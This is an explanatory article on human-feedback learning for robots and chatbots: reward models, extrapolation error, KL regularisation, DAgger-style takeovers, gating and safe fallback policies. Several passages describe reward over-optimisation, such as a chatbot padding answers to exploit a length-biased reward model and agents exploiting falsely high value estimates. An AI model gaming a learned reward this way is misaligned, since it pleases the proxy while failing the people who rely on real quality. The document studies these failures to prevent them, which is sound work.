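# Keeping learned policies within the range of human feedback: gates and conservative regularisation

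## Why a policy reaches states that no human has judged

Engineers often train robots and chatbots on human judgement because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A person shows the machine how to do a task, corrects it while it works, or picks the better of two attempts, and a learning algorithm turns those records into behaviour. The trained system later meets many more situations than the records cover. Gating and conservative regularisation limit how far the algorithm relies on human feedback, or on estimates learned from data, in situations outside the data.

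### States, actions and the forms of feedback

When a robot arm puts a mug on a shelf, the *state* is what the cameras show and how the arm is positioned at a given moment. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as moving two centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward on a real robot arm: 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other step.

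A reward that arrives only at the end does not show how good each earlier move was. The *critic* addresses this by outputting a Q-value, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the reply as a chain of decisions. The state is the question plus the tokens (word pieces) written so far, and the action is the next token. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the whole reply as one action in a single state, the question. A method that uses this second description can judge only the whole reply, so it can't single out one bad token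 as it could with the first. Under both descriptions, there is no physical result to check at the end, as there was with the shelf, so the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network that scores replies in place of a human.

Human feedback takes several forms. A *demonstration* is a full run of the task, such as steering a robot arm from table to shelf or writing out a good answer. In an *intervention*, the operator takes over while the policy is running, for example when the arm is about to knock a mug against the edge of the shelf. At that moment, Mo and colleagues store the human's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. In a *preference comparison*, the human only chooses between two replies or two stretches of robot movement. *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on preference learning for robots, describes such choices as often easier to give than demonstrations because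 they need no exact movements. It also lets the annotator record a tie.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a human prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one carpet reply a score of 2.0 and another a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a human will prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose the higher-scoring reply, the loss is 0.31 and the training step moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose the other reply, the loss is 1.31 and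 the training step pushes the scores towards each other more strongly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the formula to one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, summing the predicted reward over each clip. They compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points gives the odds of winning. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

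The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Each comparison constrains the scores of its two options and, because the network generalises, the scores of similar options. The network also gives a score, with the same apparent precision, to replies unlike anything in the data.

### Why older feedback covers less and less

The *support* of the human data is the set of states and actions it covers. States and actions that are outside the support, or too rare in the data for a reliable estimate, are *out of distribution*. This matters mainly because training is meant to change the policy from what it was when the humans gave their feedback.

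A robot that only copies demonstrations drifts by accident. If it carries a mug a centimetre off the demonstrated path, it reaches a position that no demonstrator visited, so its next action is a bit worse and the arm strays further. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) name this compounding error, along with the mismatch between training data and visited states, as the usual weakness of plain copying.

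Reinforcement learning changes a policy's behaviour by design, since it raises the probability of actions that score well. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come at the start of training, using a program that knew the true reward in place of human raters. The reward model captured only part of the true goal, because the agent went on to visit other situations. In Pong, the table-tennis video game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The early comparisons followed the true reward, but they came from a stage of play that the agent had left behind.

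The same thing happens with language models. In the standard recipe described by Ackermann and colleagues, engineers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then collect human comparisons between pairs of its replies and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score highly on that reward model. All the comparisons concern the fine-tuned model's replies, but the final stage produces a different model. The reward model predicts preferences less accurately on the new model's replies than on the old one's, a difference that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the reward-model generalisation gap.

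Ackermann and colleagues show that even an unlimited number of comparisons may not close the gap if they all concern the first model's replies. A reward model too simple to reproduce human taste exactly can only approximate it, and the approximation that fits the old replies best is generally not the one that fits the new replies best. Their toy case has one state, an action made of two numbers and a deliberately small reward model. The reward model ranked actions well near the starting policy but lost accuracy as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell.

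Dai and colleagues measured the effect on actual text. They collected replies from throughout training and identified those containing a token that the preference data did not support at that point in the sentence. These replies became more common as training went on. The reward model picked the better reply in 75.91% of comparisons when the replies were supported and in 58.10% when they were not, where chance would give 50%. A more powerful reward model, not human judges, decided which reply was better, so the figures measure agreement between two networks, but this would not easily explain so large a drop.

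### Missing states and missing actions

The data can have two kinds of gap, and they have different consequences. In the first, the state is new. For example, the mug is lying on its side, which happens in no recorded run. In the second, the state is familiar but the action is new. For example, the arm is in front of the shelf, as it was in a hundred runs, but nobody tried letting go of the mug from above.

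The difference comes from the way a critic learns. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Here r is the reward received and γ, a number just below 1, discounts future rewards. The next state s′ comes from the records, but the next action π(s′) comes from the policy being trained and may be unlike anything in the records. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that unfamiliar actions therefore corrupt the value estimates during training, before unfamiliar states cause problems in use. If the critic gives an untried action a falsely high value, that value enters the next target, and the critic learns to repeat it.

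For a chatbot, the two gaps merge because each token becomes part of the state for the next one. After a single odd token, the policy generates the rest of the reply from unfamiliar states.

### False values and misplaced guidance

*Extrapolation error* is the error a learned signal makes outside the range of its training data. It takes two forms, which need different remedies. One is a false value, where the critic or reward model gives a state or action the wrong value and training steers the policy towards it. The other is misplaced guidance, where human advice that was right in one state is applied in another where the same human would have advised something else.

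This example uses invented numbers to show how a false value affects which action the policy chooses. The arm holds the mug in front of the shelf and can take one of three actions.

| Action | Times tried | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the mug slowly | 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Slide it in from the side | 25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Let go from above | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The critic's estimates are nearly right for both actions that it has data on. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate and drops the mug. The error also spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.9, the step leading to this position gets a target of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, when the best that the arm could achieve from there is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72.

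If the critic had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction, its estimate for letting go would have been −0.75, and the policy would have harmlessly passed over that action. Errors across all untried actions may well average out to zero, but errors at the actions the policy selects do not, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as gross overestimation and policies that exploit value that does not exist.

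Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for this problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and data, to control a simulated hopping robot. One agent collected the data by acting, and the other only learned from it. The second did much worse in every trial. Expert data alone did not prevent the problem. When given a million recorded steps from a trained expert agent, the learner soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

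An agent that can act can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it and seeing the disappointing result. For this reason, researchers usually treat extrapolation error as a problem of learning from fixed records, as *For SALE* (2023) notes. But the same paper also found the error in agents that were still collecting data, after the network's internal description of an action was enlarged from 8 numbers to 256. With a real robot arm, trying an overrated action can break a mug. This kind of correction is only partly available to a chatbot in training. The chatbot constantly produces new text, but if no human judges that text, the reward model stays fixed.

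A policy can apply human guidance in the wrong states even without an overestimate. Suppose the operator has intervened ten times, always near the edge of the shelf and always by pulling the gripper upwards. If training turns this into a general tendency to move up, the gripper will rise from the table before it has closed on the mug, even though all ten corrections were right. Mo and colleagues vary the strength of human guidance from state to state for this reason. They have preference data only where someone intervened, so applying the guidance with equal strength everywhere would risk extending it to states that it does not fit.

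The two errors can also combine. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model that learns length as a predictor of preference. Raters may have had good reason to prefer long answers to the questions they saw. When the reward model also favours long answers to a question that needs one word, misplaced guidance has become a false value, and the optimiser will pad the answer to raise its score.

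### Where the methods intervene

Some methods act on the data. DAgger, an algorithm for imitation learning, asks an expert to label the states that the learner has reached, then retrains on everything collected so far. The counterpart for chatbots is to have people judge fresh replies from the current best policy and train a new reward model on those judgements. Long Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022, according to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025). This is the most direct remedy, but Ackermann and colleagues call it costly and slow. Their cheaper alternative gives more weight to old comparisons whose replies the current policy would be likely to produce. However, *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that weighting cannot reconstruct state-action pairs that are absent from the records.

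Other methods leave the data unchanged and use a number called a gate to set how strongly human guidance influences the policy in each state. They mainly address misplaced guidance.

There are two main defences against false values. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts methods that keep the policy from taking actions outside the dataset with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values instead. In the mug example, the first approach would rule out letting go from above, while the second would still allow it but give it a value well under 0.78. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, adds methods that estimate how uncertain each Q-value is and use that uncertainty to detect unfamiliar states or actions.

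Chatbot training relies mostly on a distance penalty, which the trainer subtracts from the learned reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation in the field as of 2026. It is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the learned reward rises while true quality stalls or falls.

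### Who is acting, and what counts

The word "gate" has two meanings in this literature, and papers rarely stop to separate them. A *gate on control* decides who is acting now. Kelly and colleagues write the policy that runs during data collection as

$$\pi(x) = g(x)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(x) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,\pi_{\text{robot}}(x)$$

where g(x) is 1 if the human judges state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. (The full version also allows for the human seeing more than the robot's sensors record.) In DAgger a weighted coin toss takes the place of the human's judgement. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) distinguishes human-gated systems, in which the person decides when to step in, from robot-gated ones, in which the machine calls for help, for instance when several copies of the policy disagree about the next action. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) triggers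 a takeover when a vision-language model's estimate of task progress goes wrong, for example by dropping suddenly. *BlenDAgger* (2026) does without a switch and mixes the human's action with the policy's.

A *gate on supervision* decides how much a human signal counts in training. In its simplest form it multiplies one term of the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\beta(s)\,L_{\text{human}}$$

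The constant λ sets the overall weight of human guidance, and β(s), between 0 and 1, adjusts that weight for each state. Where β(s) is close to 0, the policy learns almost entirely from the task reward. Changing β(s) affects the learning update, not who controls the arm, and the update may run on stored records while the arm is idle.

A gate on control affects which data are collected. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, record the human's actions only while the human is in charge. A gate on supervision affects how the data are used afterwards. The two are independent, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that engineers can select and weight intervention records regardless of who requested the help. Mo and colleagues use both on their robot. An operator can override the arm with a hand controller, and a learned weight adjusts how much the policy learns from the overrides.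 The notation does not distinguish the two gates, since β stands for the bias of the coin in DAgger, the learned weight in *OHP-RL* and the strength of the KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' work on chatbots.

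## What demonstrations do for safety, and where their protection ends

Both kinds of gate act on a policy that already does something sensible, and on a real robot that policy often begins as a copy of a person. An arm whose network starts from random weights would flail about, and the mug would not last long. *Behaviour cloning* avoids this. Engineers record demonstrations, split them into pairs of a state s and the action a that the human took there, and train the policy to give the human's actions a high probability:

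$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

D is the set of recorded pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.11 if the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Calculating the loss needs no reward or trial and error, so the arm can stay switched off until the policy imitates a person reasonably well.

Demonstrations also pass on rules that nobody wrote down. Suppose the operator always carries the mug around a laptop on the table. The cloned policy learns the detour too, even though the reward has no term for laptops. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, build a training method on this effect. They assume that the demonstrator respects certain constraints without listing them, and they let the policy pursue its reward only while it stays close to the demonstrated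 behaviour. They justify this with a result from Achiam and colleagues (2017), who proved that the KL divergence between two policies limits how far their expected costs can differ. A policy that closely matches a careful person will therefore be nearly as careful, whatever the person was being careful about. It will also make the demonstrator's careless mistakes about as often as the demonstrator did. The match has to be very good, because even a small deviation from the human's behaviour can raise the expected cost a lot.

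### How a one per cent error adds up

Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the human's, averaged over the states in the human's own runs. Each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if the mug is off course or broken. Until its first mistake the policy passes through the same kinds of states as the human did, so ε describes its error rate there. The probability of at least one mistake in the run is then at most Tε. After a mistake the arm may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where ε no longer applies. In the worst case the policy gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most T. Multiplying the two gives

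$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{human}}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in this form. They also point to constructed problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound T²ε is 100 steps. A run of 100 steps can't lose more than that, so the bound rules nothing out. If the policy has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error, it makes a mistake in 63% of these runs and loses about 37 steps per run on average. In a run of 10 steps it loses about half a step on average, so a run ten times as long loses about seventy times as many steps.

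DAgger reduces this growth because, over several rounds of retraining, the human also labels the states the policy itself reaches. ε is now the error rate on those states, including the ones that follow a mistake.

The proof that this makes the cost grow linearly imagines runs in which the policy acts first and the human finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the policy's action at that step differs from the human's, which happens with average probability ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human handles everything afterwards. Each shift then adds at most uε on average, and it takes T shifts to move the handover from the start of the run to the end:

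$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{human}}) + uT\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 100 under the first bound. But u depends on the task. It is small when a mug drifts a centimetre off course, because a competent person brings it back within a few steps. If dropping the mug ruins the rest of the run, u is close to T and the two bounds are nearly the same. DAgger's theoretical advantage is therefore largest for recoverable mistakes, which are seldom the ones people worry about most.

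The full theorem for DAgger has further conditions. Its ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds combined, which may be higher than the error on demonstrations alone because one network must fit a wider range of situations. The loss must be strongly convex, which it generally isn't for deep networks. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT if each round has unlimited runs, or to u²T² if each has only a few. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the resulting policies is good, so the engineers still have to find it. It also assumes that a human can name the right action in any state, including states they would never have reached themselves.

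Later work has weakened the case against plain cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* counts disagreements with the human, while the log loss at the start of this section also depends on how much probability the policy gave to the human's action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses how many demonstrations cloning needs with this log loss. If the human always takes the same action in the same state, and the policy uses one rule at every step, the number grows linearly with the length of the run. Theorists had previously shown this only for methods that consult the human during training. The number does not depend on the length of the run if the total reward also has a fixed range and the class of policies is simple enough. If the human's actions vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition much like a small u makes it linear again.

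The exception matters for robots. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats the operator's actions as random because people cannot repeat a continuous movement exactly. All of these results compare the policy with the human in the same environment, so they give no guarantee if, for example, a shelf is moved.

### Giving the human the wheel

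A person at the controls can prevent accidents while a policy trains. That doesn't establish whether the finished policy has fewer accidents on its own, or how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Robotics papers use "safe" for all three, so it helps to check what each experiment counted.

Plain DAgger is awkward for human drivers because either the partly trained policy drives while they label its states without feeling the effect of their own actions, or control switches at random between them and the policy. Kelly and colleagues argue that drivers experience this switching as a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect, which makes their labels worse. In HG-DAgger, the human watches, turns the steering wheel to take over, and presses a button to hand back control. The recorded corrections therefore come from periods when a person was driving normally.

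The test task was to weave between stationary cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the human's actions, and then received about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. Kelly and colleagues measured harm directly, as collisions and road departures per metre. In simulation, with every policy tested on the same eight obstacle layouts, both rates fell faster and more steadily under HG-DAgger than under DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag caused this, but they did not test it separately.

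Those rates were measured with the policies driving alone, so they reflect behaviour after training. The argument that training itself is safer rests on the design, which lets a person step in before a crash. This works only if the person notices the danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule out their method for tasks where humans can't react quickly enough. They also trained a physical car with a safety driver on board, but the obstacles were simulated.

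HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. Its policy is an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and the spread of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm records this uncertainty whenever the human takes over and sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the recorded values, because by then the policy is close to its final form. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to predict where the finished policy would drive badly. They proposed, as future work, switching to a more cautious controller when the uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

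HG-DAgger only imitates, so the policy learns to copy clumsy corrections too. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead uses human data for reinforcement learning. It keeps two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations, and the online buffer stores every step the robot takes. Steps on which the human intervenes go into both.

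Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) adopt this arrangement in *HiL-ResRL* and follow HIL-SERL in drawing half of each training batch from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the online buffer 38,000, each demonstration step is sampled 19 times as often as each online step. Successful runs are rare early in training, and this repetition gives the critic enough of them to learn from. It also grounds the critic's values for the human's actions in a good deal of real data. But HIL-SERL has no term that holds the policy to those actions, so the policy can become faster than the operator, and can also leave the support of the data if the critic overrates actions outside it.

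Liu and colleagues also measured harm during training, which too few studies do. They froze a policy cloned from demonstrations and trained a small network to add corrections to its movements, with a scale factor that keeps the corrections small. The hardest task was pushing a plug into a socket that the robot's gripper partly hid from the cameras. In one hour of training without a human, the arm made 15 automatic emergency stops, which excessive force or joint limits can trigger, compared with 2 when a human could correct it.

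The difference is large, but it comes from one task and one hour per method. The operator could also end a run by hand when the arm got into a dangerous position, so some emergency stops may have been avoided because the operator stepped in first. That is still an improvement for the people standing next to the robot, but it doesn't show that the finished policy would press less hard when nobody is watching.

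### When the machine requests a takeover

Constant supervision tires people and makes them miss things, so robot-gated systems request help only at certain moments. EnsembleDAgger, for example, does so when its ensemble disagrees. Disagreement tends to indicate that a state is new, but new states are not always dangerous. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a dangerous state that such a system missed in a driving simulator. The car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but the uncertainty estimate was low, so the system did not request help. They explain that the estimate no longer marks a dangerous region as uncertain once the policy has visited it a few times.

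*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) adds a risk trigger to the novelty trigger, so it requests help in states that are novel or risky. It learns to estimate how likely the policy is to reach its goal from the current state, and calls the human when that estimate falls below a threshold. If a mug were slipping from the gripper while the arm was in a familiar position in front of the shelf, this would set off the risk trigger but not the novelty trigger. Because the risk estimate is learned, it is subject to extrapolation error in the states where help would be most useful.

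AGSA, a system by Xue and colleagues, trains its gate on human feedback. A gating network estimates the long-term value of calling the human and of leaving the policy in control in the current state, then chooses the option with the higher value. After a call, the human drives for a few steps and then gives feedback on whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one. The driving policy never trains on the human's actions, which may be poor. Instead, it receives a penalty of −1 for the action just before each call and must learn from this to avoid further calls.

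Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who knew little about the simulator, and added random delays to the controls to make the students' driving worse. They counted *safety cost*, which is incurred when the car hits something or leaves the road, both during training and afterwards on new maps with new traffic. The human and the policy together drove 20,000 steps in training.

| Method | Safety cost, all of training | Safety cost per test run | Average test reward | Test runs completed |
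|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | no driving by the policy | 2.17 | 113 | 7% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 55 | 8.38 | 38 | 0% |
| AGSA | 51 | 5.78 | 264 | 40% |

AGSA had the lowest safety cost in training of all the methods that let the policy drive during training. GAIL, an imitation method without human takeovers, accumulated a cost of 25,900 over two million steps, about five times as much per step as AGSA. But methods that did well on one measure did not always do well on the others. EnsembleDAgger was almost as safe as AGSA in training but had the worst accident record afterwards. The cloned policy had less than half of AGSA's safety cost per run but completed hardly any runs.

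Xue and colleagues attribute GAIL's low safety cost in testing to the car stopping early, which gives it fewer chances to crash. Dividing safety cost by reward roughly corrects for this, and gives similar results for cloning (about 0.019) and AGSA (about 0.022). On this evidence, AGSA made training safer and the finished policy much more capable, but it did not make the finished policy safer than a clone. The averages come from three training runs per method.

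Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replace most of the human's interventions with automatic ones. Their system keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and adds a scheduler that chooses what controls the arm for the next stretch. It can choose the learned policy, a controller that steers the gripper back to the path of a successful demonstration, or a task-specific program that locates the objects and carries out fixed movements. The scheduler learns from experience which choice works best, with a small penalty for each use of help.

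If the helpers are reliable, a scheduler like this could keep choosing them and never detect that the policy has improved. It therefore has to periodically let the policy act unaided for a set number of steps. It lengthens these trials when the policy keeps up with the demonstration and shortens them when the policy strays too far from it. A human can still override everything in an emergency.

Across five tasks on a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.67% of test runs, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. Humans controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. Software provided nearly all the help instead, and the total share of steps with help was 56.04%, almost the same as under HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues tried two of the tasks without the task-specific program, success fell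 to zero on both, so a good deal of human knowledge had gone into the code.

Lin and colleagues measured task completion and human effort, but did not report collisions, damage or excessive force. The fall in human control could mean that the arm got into less danger, that the automatic helpers dealt with the danger, or that these tasks were less dangerous to begin with. According to Lin and colleagues, the remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could still reach unsafe states.

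### What happened when someone moved the bin

Zhao and colleagues tested what a policy does on a real robot arm when the world changes in the middle of a task, which none of the experiments above shows. They compared HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, ConRFT and their own method, SiLRI. ConRFT fine-tunes a large robot model with a mixture of cloning and Q-learning. SiLRI holds the policy closer to human actions where people act consistently.

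Experimenters first tested each policy with the objects in the same starting positions as in training, then tested it with interference. In the first task, an experimenter moved a trash bin to one of five new positions and angles as the gripper approached its lid, three times each. In the second, the robot pushed a T-shaped block, which the experimenter shifted in one of five directions. In the third, the experimenter moved a decorative knot just before the robot could pick it up and hang it on a hook. In the fourth, the interference was a spoon sliding along the rim of its bowl. Each method had 15 trials per task. The table gives success rates without and with interference.

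| Method | Close trash bin | Push block | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

On the trash bin, HG-DAgger fell from 14 successes in 15 trials to one. In a standard test, this policy would have looked nearly reliable. The corrections in its training data were recoveries from its own mistakes while the bin stood still. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of online cloning tends to overfit to a limited set of states. HIL-SERL, which uses reinforcement learning, also lost most of its successes on the bin, so reinforcement learning alone did not solve the problem.

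SiLRI kept 14 of its 15 successes there but dropped from 15 to 8 on the knot. The arm usually found the knot in its new position and moved above it, but the gripper then failed to close. SiLRI trains the gripper only with simple behaviour cloning, while it trains the arm's movement with reinforcement learning.

Each trial changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. On the disturbed block, SiLRI succeeded seven times and HG-DAgger four, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap on the trash bin is far too wide to be luck in the trials, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs for this test, so retraining might produce a different gap.

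The test also measures success, not harm. A trial counted as a success if the robot recovered within a time limit. A gripper that missed the lid and one that crushed it would both have counted as failures, though only the second is an accident. Kelly, Xue, Liu and their colleagues measured some kind of harm, but mostly under conditions close to training. Xue and colleagues moved furthest from those conditions by testing on new maps and traffic, where the clone had a lower safety cost per run than AGSA. Zhao and colleagues changed the situation much more abruptly but counted only completed tasks. A direct test of safety in unfamiliar states would have to measure harm under conditions far from training.

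### A cautious policy to fall back on

In the systems above, protection during training depends on a person or on helpers that engineers judged reliable. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Its method, SOOPER, is a gate on control in which a second policy, rather than a human, takes over. This *prior policy* is cautious and may be mediocre at the task. Engineers can train it in a simulator or on stored data, including demonstrations.

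The engineers first define a cost for harmful events and a budget d for the total cost of a run. SOOPER also learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, along with an estimate of how uncertain the model is in each state. Before each action of the learning policy, it calculates

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t)$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far. Q_c estimates the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and the prior policy handles the rest, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain so that the estimate is cautious. If Φ is below d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

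For example, if the budget is 10 and a run has already accumulated a cost of 6, an action with an estimated further cost of 3 after discounting brings the total to 9, so the robot may try it. An action with an estimate of 5 brings the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. The second action may be harmless, but if the model has little data about it, the uncertainty penalty alone can push the total over the budget. As the data grow, the penalty shrinks and the learning policy can try more actions.

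The learning policy practises mostly inside the learned model, where its mistakes do no real damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the real system would have switched to the prior policy, and the learning policy then receives only a conservative estimate of the reward the prior would have obtained. It is therefore rewarded for finding behaviour that is better than the prior's and safe enough for the run to continue.

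Under its assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. Because the guarantee limits the average cost, a single run can still exceed the budget. The guarantee also covers only the harms included in the cost function, so it doesn't rule out scratching a table if nobody assigned a cost to scratches.

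The proof depends on four assumptions. First, random disturbances must follow a bell curve or something similar. Second, small changes in state or action must change the outcome, reward and cost only by limited amounts, and the engineers must know those limits. Third, the system's true behaviour must be smooth enough for the model to learn from limited data, again with a known bound, and the model's uncertainty estimates must be right. Fourth, the prior policy must already be safe, which means it stays within the budget under every version of the world that fits the initial knowledge. A further condition limits the prior policy's true cost in all states, including any that its training data missed.

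Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on two sets of simulated control tasks and on physical hardware, and they report that it was safer and performed better than competing methods. The experiments use neural networks in place of the smooth models in the theory, so the results are evidence that the method works in practice but do not confirm that the theory's assumptions hold.

How much demonstrations can contribute depends on the last assumption. A policy that only imitates the demonstrations has no limit on what it does away from the demonstrated path, and the trash bin test shows how badly it can perform there. Wendl and colleagues suggest using stored data to train a usable prior policy in a learned model that penalises the policy for leaving the data. Without such a step, SOOPER could respond to an unfamiliar situation by switching to a policy no better prepared for it than the one it replaced.

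## What an intervention tells, and how far it can be extended

When an operator takes over because a mug is heading for the edge of the shelf, the log records the state, the action the policy was about to take and the action the operator took instead, but not the reason. The operator may have wanted exactly this movement, or any movement other than the policy's, or may have been unhappy with the last three seconds as a whole. A training method has to assume one of these, and the assumption affects what the policy learns about all the states in which the operator didn't intervene.

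### Four readings of one takeover

The simplest way to interpret an intervention is as an action to copy, as in HG-DAgger. Copying doesn't teach the policy what to do in states where nobody took over, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from nearby examples. Copying also teaches the policy any clumsy corrections. *ROVE* (2026), which presents a training method for humanoid robots, reports that when operators take over a robot with dexterous hands that is close to failing, even skilled ones hesitate, pull the hands back or spend a while adjusting to the robot's posture before they make progress. HG-DAgger copied those moments too, and on both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

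A more modest reading of an intervention is that the person's action was better than the policy's in that state. Both actions may be poor, and the comparison covers no others. To use the preference in other states, a method needs a way to generalise it.

A takeover can also count against the steps before it. *RLIF* (2023) derives its whole reward from the expert's decision to intervene, so it needs no task reward and doesn't rely heavily on the expert correcting well. If the step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, all other steps get 0, and γ is 0.9, the critic learns a value of −0.9 one step earlier and −0.81 two steps earlier. A state from which the policy never provokes a takeover has a value of 0, the highest possible. The absence of a takeover is therefore treated as full approval, which is reasonable only if the person was paying attention and would have reacted. The timing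 of the penalty matters too. *ROVE* places it at the end of the operator's hesitant phase, so that the hesitation counts as part of the failure and not of the recovery.

Finally, a takeover can be read as a hint about what to try. The policy tries the person's action more often, and the task reward determines whether it was any good. States without takeovers keep their ordinary values. This reading requires a task reward, which the other three readings don't need. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) argues for it based on a study of how people intervene.

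### What people did in the Q-OIL study

Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The arm learned with HIL-SERL's method while the supervisors watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. About 40,000 of the steps came from takeovers.

To judge these steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task. Each policy's critic supplied the reference values Q\*(s,a) for an action and V\*(s) for a state. Because later rewards count for less, a high value predicts that the reference policy will finish soon.

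Before a takeover, V\* had typically levelled off or fallen over several steps, so the robot was no longer getting closer to finishing. People don't appear to have been reacting to single bad actions. Judged by their reference values against the reference policy's own choice, the policy's actions were about as good in states where people intervened as in states where they left the robot alone.

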